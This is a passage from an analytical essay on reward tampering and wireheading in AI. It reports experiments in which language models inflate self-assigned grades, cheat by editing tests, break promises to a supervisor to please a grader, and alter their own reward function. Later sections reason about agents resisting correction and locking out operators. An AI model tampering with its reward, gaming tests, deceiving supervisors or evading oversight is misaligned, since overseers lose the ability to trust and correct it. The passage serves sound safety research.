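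Building on this point, Turner argues in his 2022 essay that the usual kinds of training are unlikely to produce a "reward optimizer", an agent that would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The trash-collecting AI gets its updates while dealing with trash, so training strengthens its habits of recognizing trash, picking it up and putting it in the can. Even if it later finds out what the button does, it has no history of acting for the sake of button presses.

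He even expects a capable AI to avoid the button. An AI that cares about picking up trash could foresee that pressing the button would make it care about pressing instead, leaving the trash on the floor. He accepts that an AI might press the button by accident early in training, so he advises keeping it out of reach, as a parent would keep cocaine out of a crib, until the AI can foresee the effects.

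Some learning methods have been proven to find the best possible policy, but Turner argues that these proofs don't show that a real agent would tamper with its reward, because they assume that the agent explores every option. A real agent that tried everything at least once would soon destroy itself. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward by definition, would tamper, but he doesn't think real training produces anything like it.

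Turner can accept that 95 is more than 60, but he disputes that a trained AI will choose between plans by adding up their rewards.

One reply is that many AI systems do choose in roughly this way. According to the forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The post asked for proofs or experiments to settle the question. Turner has since added a note limiting his essay to methods that adjust behavior directly from rewards, without using a model of the world to plan, so the two positions are partly about different algorithms. An agent that searches through possible futures for the one with the most reward can discover tampering without first stumbling on it by chance.

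Turner also found a weakness in his own argument. In his 2025 essay, he writes that he had been thinking of agents that start training without any idea of reward. But a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about rewards, and about AI systems that pursue them, before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that further training could strengthen. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce one by itself.

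He adds that most of what people call reward hacking in current models isn't evidence against his view. A model that writes the expected answers into its code instead of solving the problem has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but that doesn't show it would rather have the score than pass them. As an example of actual tampering, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually encouraged its model Claude to change its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

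Metoyer cites the same experiment as evidence that training on tasks that are easy to cheat can lead to tampering. Both readings are fair. Claude tampered only about once in 4,000 trials, but even rare tampering matters because the update rule can strengthen any behavior that occurs in training and earns high rewards. If those trials had been part of further training and had earned high rewards, tampering could have become more common.

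The clearest case of someone reasoning from the popular image is a comment under Turner's 2025 essay. The commenter finds it plausible that AI systems will care about literal reward because "if humans could reliably wire head, many people would try it," and adds that people get addicted to drugs. The link between this feature of the image and an intuition about AI is therefore documented, but only in a single comment.

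The comparison between people and AI is weaker than it looks. Nobody has offered healthy people a reliable pleasure electrode, and Smart doubted that most of us would welcome one. Addiction mainly shows what happens after people have tried a drug. Many take their first dose because they expect to enjoy it, but they already want enjoyment. Turner makes the same objection to an analogy that OpenAI used to explain reward hacking, pointing out that the people in it already want money, whereas an AI does not start out wanting reward.

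### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting gave two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, an easy way to raise their own reward. The three tasks were deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news story in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds.

One experiment compared three ways of rewarding a model. In the first, the reward depended on an outside measure of the answer's quality. In the second, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward. The second and third used the same instructions, so any difference in their results should come from the model's control over its reward.

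When Llama's reward was the grade it gave its own summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of the summaries stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under outside grading. Across the experiment, models that controlled their reward overrated their summaries by as much as 0.92, but their answers about film reviews by only about 0.20.

The 0.92 figure exaggerates the effect of controlling the reward. Models in the second arrangement overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even though they gained nothing by it, so control over the reward added about 0.37. The quality measure also counts how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so even a good summary scores well below 1, and an honest high rating would look inflated.

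Models that graded their own work sometimes still did the task well. Mistral reached 75 percent accuracy in arithmetic while inflating its grades. Giving an answer a high grade takes no time away from working it out, whereas the stereotypical wirehead gives up everything else to press the button.

This is good evidence that reward tampering is reinforced once a model tries it, but almost no evidence that models plan to tamper. The models had to grade themselves in every round, so a generous grade was bound to appear early, and the update rule would then reinforce it. No model had to discover that it could control its reward or make any effort to do so.

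### Models that side with their grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) came closer to testing whether a model acts on its beliefs about reward. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually a program, scores the model's work. A model that aims to please the grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore created conflicts between the two.

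The researchers changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies followed the grader, they would write code in opposite styles. The researchers repeated the experiment with users, and with an invented European law, in place of OpenAI's leaders.

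During the run, the model's answers increasingly favored the grader, on average across 14 coding tests. The results changed much less when the documents set the leaders against users, or either of them against the law. So the later versions had not simply become more responsive to anyone in authority.

The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task. A late version of the model broke its promise 87 percent of the time when, according to the documents, the grader cared about finishing the task and the leaders cared about honesty. It did so 9 percent of the time when the grader cared about honesty and the leaders cared about finishing the task. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

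The late version broke its promise about as often before reading the documents as after, so the 87 percent does not mean that the documents taught it to lie. The 9 percent is more informative, because the late version became honest when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, even though its developers supposedly did not.

Højmark and colleagues also studied models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding problems until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In one evaluation of coding style, the original gpt-oss-120b model shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while the version that cheated shifted by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

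These results make the update rule less reassuring. The model changed its behavior after reading documents that described what the grader rewarded, even though it got no reward for acting on them. A model that has learned a general habit of doing whatever its grader rewards can apply that habit to an action it has never been rewarded for. This is much closer to planning than to repeating an action that happened to be rewarded.

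The researchers did not measure tampering. A model that uses single quotation marks because it thinks the grader likes them is not tampering with the grader. The researchers suggest that an extreme reward-seeker might try to seize the reward process, but their tests gave it no opportunity to do so. Their method also can't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. The trend over time comes from a single training run, so other runs might show a different one.

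### After the agent has control

Niven's dead man in the armchair harmed nobody, and his killer had no need to worry that he would fight to keep the droud. B-19 and the woman with the thalamic electrode objected to losing their devices, but they had little power to stop other people from interfering.

A tampering AI might have more power and would have a reason to use it. Suppose the agent that has gained control of its reward has 95 steps left, and after each step there is a 1 percent chance that someone notices and cuts off its reward for good. That risk lowers its expected total from 95 to about 62. If it could remove the risk by spending ten steps locking people out, and nobody caught it in the meantime, it would get 85.

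Oversight helps by lowering the expected reward from tampering. With the same numbers, a 1 percent chance of discovery at each step makes tampering barely better than the 60 points for honest work, and a slightly higher chance would make it worse. But this works only if the agent can't interfere with the oversight. If it can, it also has a reason to get rid of the operators who make tampering risky.

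How far an agent would go to protect its future reward depends on how much reward is at stake. An agent that cares only about the next 95 steps gains little from elaborate defenses, but one that cares about reward for years to come could gain a great deal from reducing even a very small risk.

An agent can also have reason to resist interference without wanting reward for its own sake. In a footnote to Turner's 2022 essay, fellow researcher Quintin Pope writes that the trash-collecting AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from using it to change what the AI cares about. Pope describes this as seeking power rather than reward.

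Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem in a grid world containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly favors rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change what the function rewards by stepping on certain tiles. A standard agent that maximizes its observed reward will make both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collect both. So an agent may keep working after it tampers successfully, because it still has to earn the reward.

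One proposed remedy for wireheading is to have the agent judge every plan by its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing by switching to a function that always gives the maximum, because its current function still gives a low reward to a world without rocks in the goal area. But if the agent also foresees that a different function would change its future behavior, it has a reason to protect the current one. In the grid world, it resists correction by avoiding the user and continues to collect rocks.

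They also describe an agent that plans as if its current reward function would stay in force whatever happens. It has no reason to avoid the user or step on the tiles, so it accepts the correction and ends up collecting diamonds. However, it won't protect its reward function against accidents. All these results depend on assumptions, for example that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could see the function, an agent might change it to persuade them that it was willing to cooperate.

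The argument that an agent would guard its reward is sound for agents that maximize reward and can see far enough ahead. The experiments on self-grading and resettable needs don't test it, because nobody tried to take the reset action away from Metoyer's agents or the grades away from Africa and Ting's models. These systems may look passive because nothing threatened their reward, as B-19 did when nobody was trying to disconnect his stimulator.

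Someone who pictures a wirehead in an armchair could easily conclude that an AI that tampers with its reward will merely stop being useful. Bostrom's example of a machine that lost interest in physics is close to this idea, but he did not mention wireheads. In the discussion of Turner's 2025 essay, one commenter suggests that a true reward optimizer might become confused and incoherent in use, and that this might even be good, because it would have no reward signal left to pursue. The commenter does not argue that wireheads are harmless. It is plausible but undocumented that the popular image led people to expect a tampering AI to be merely useless.
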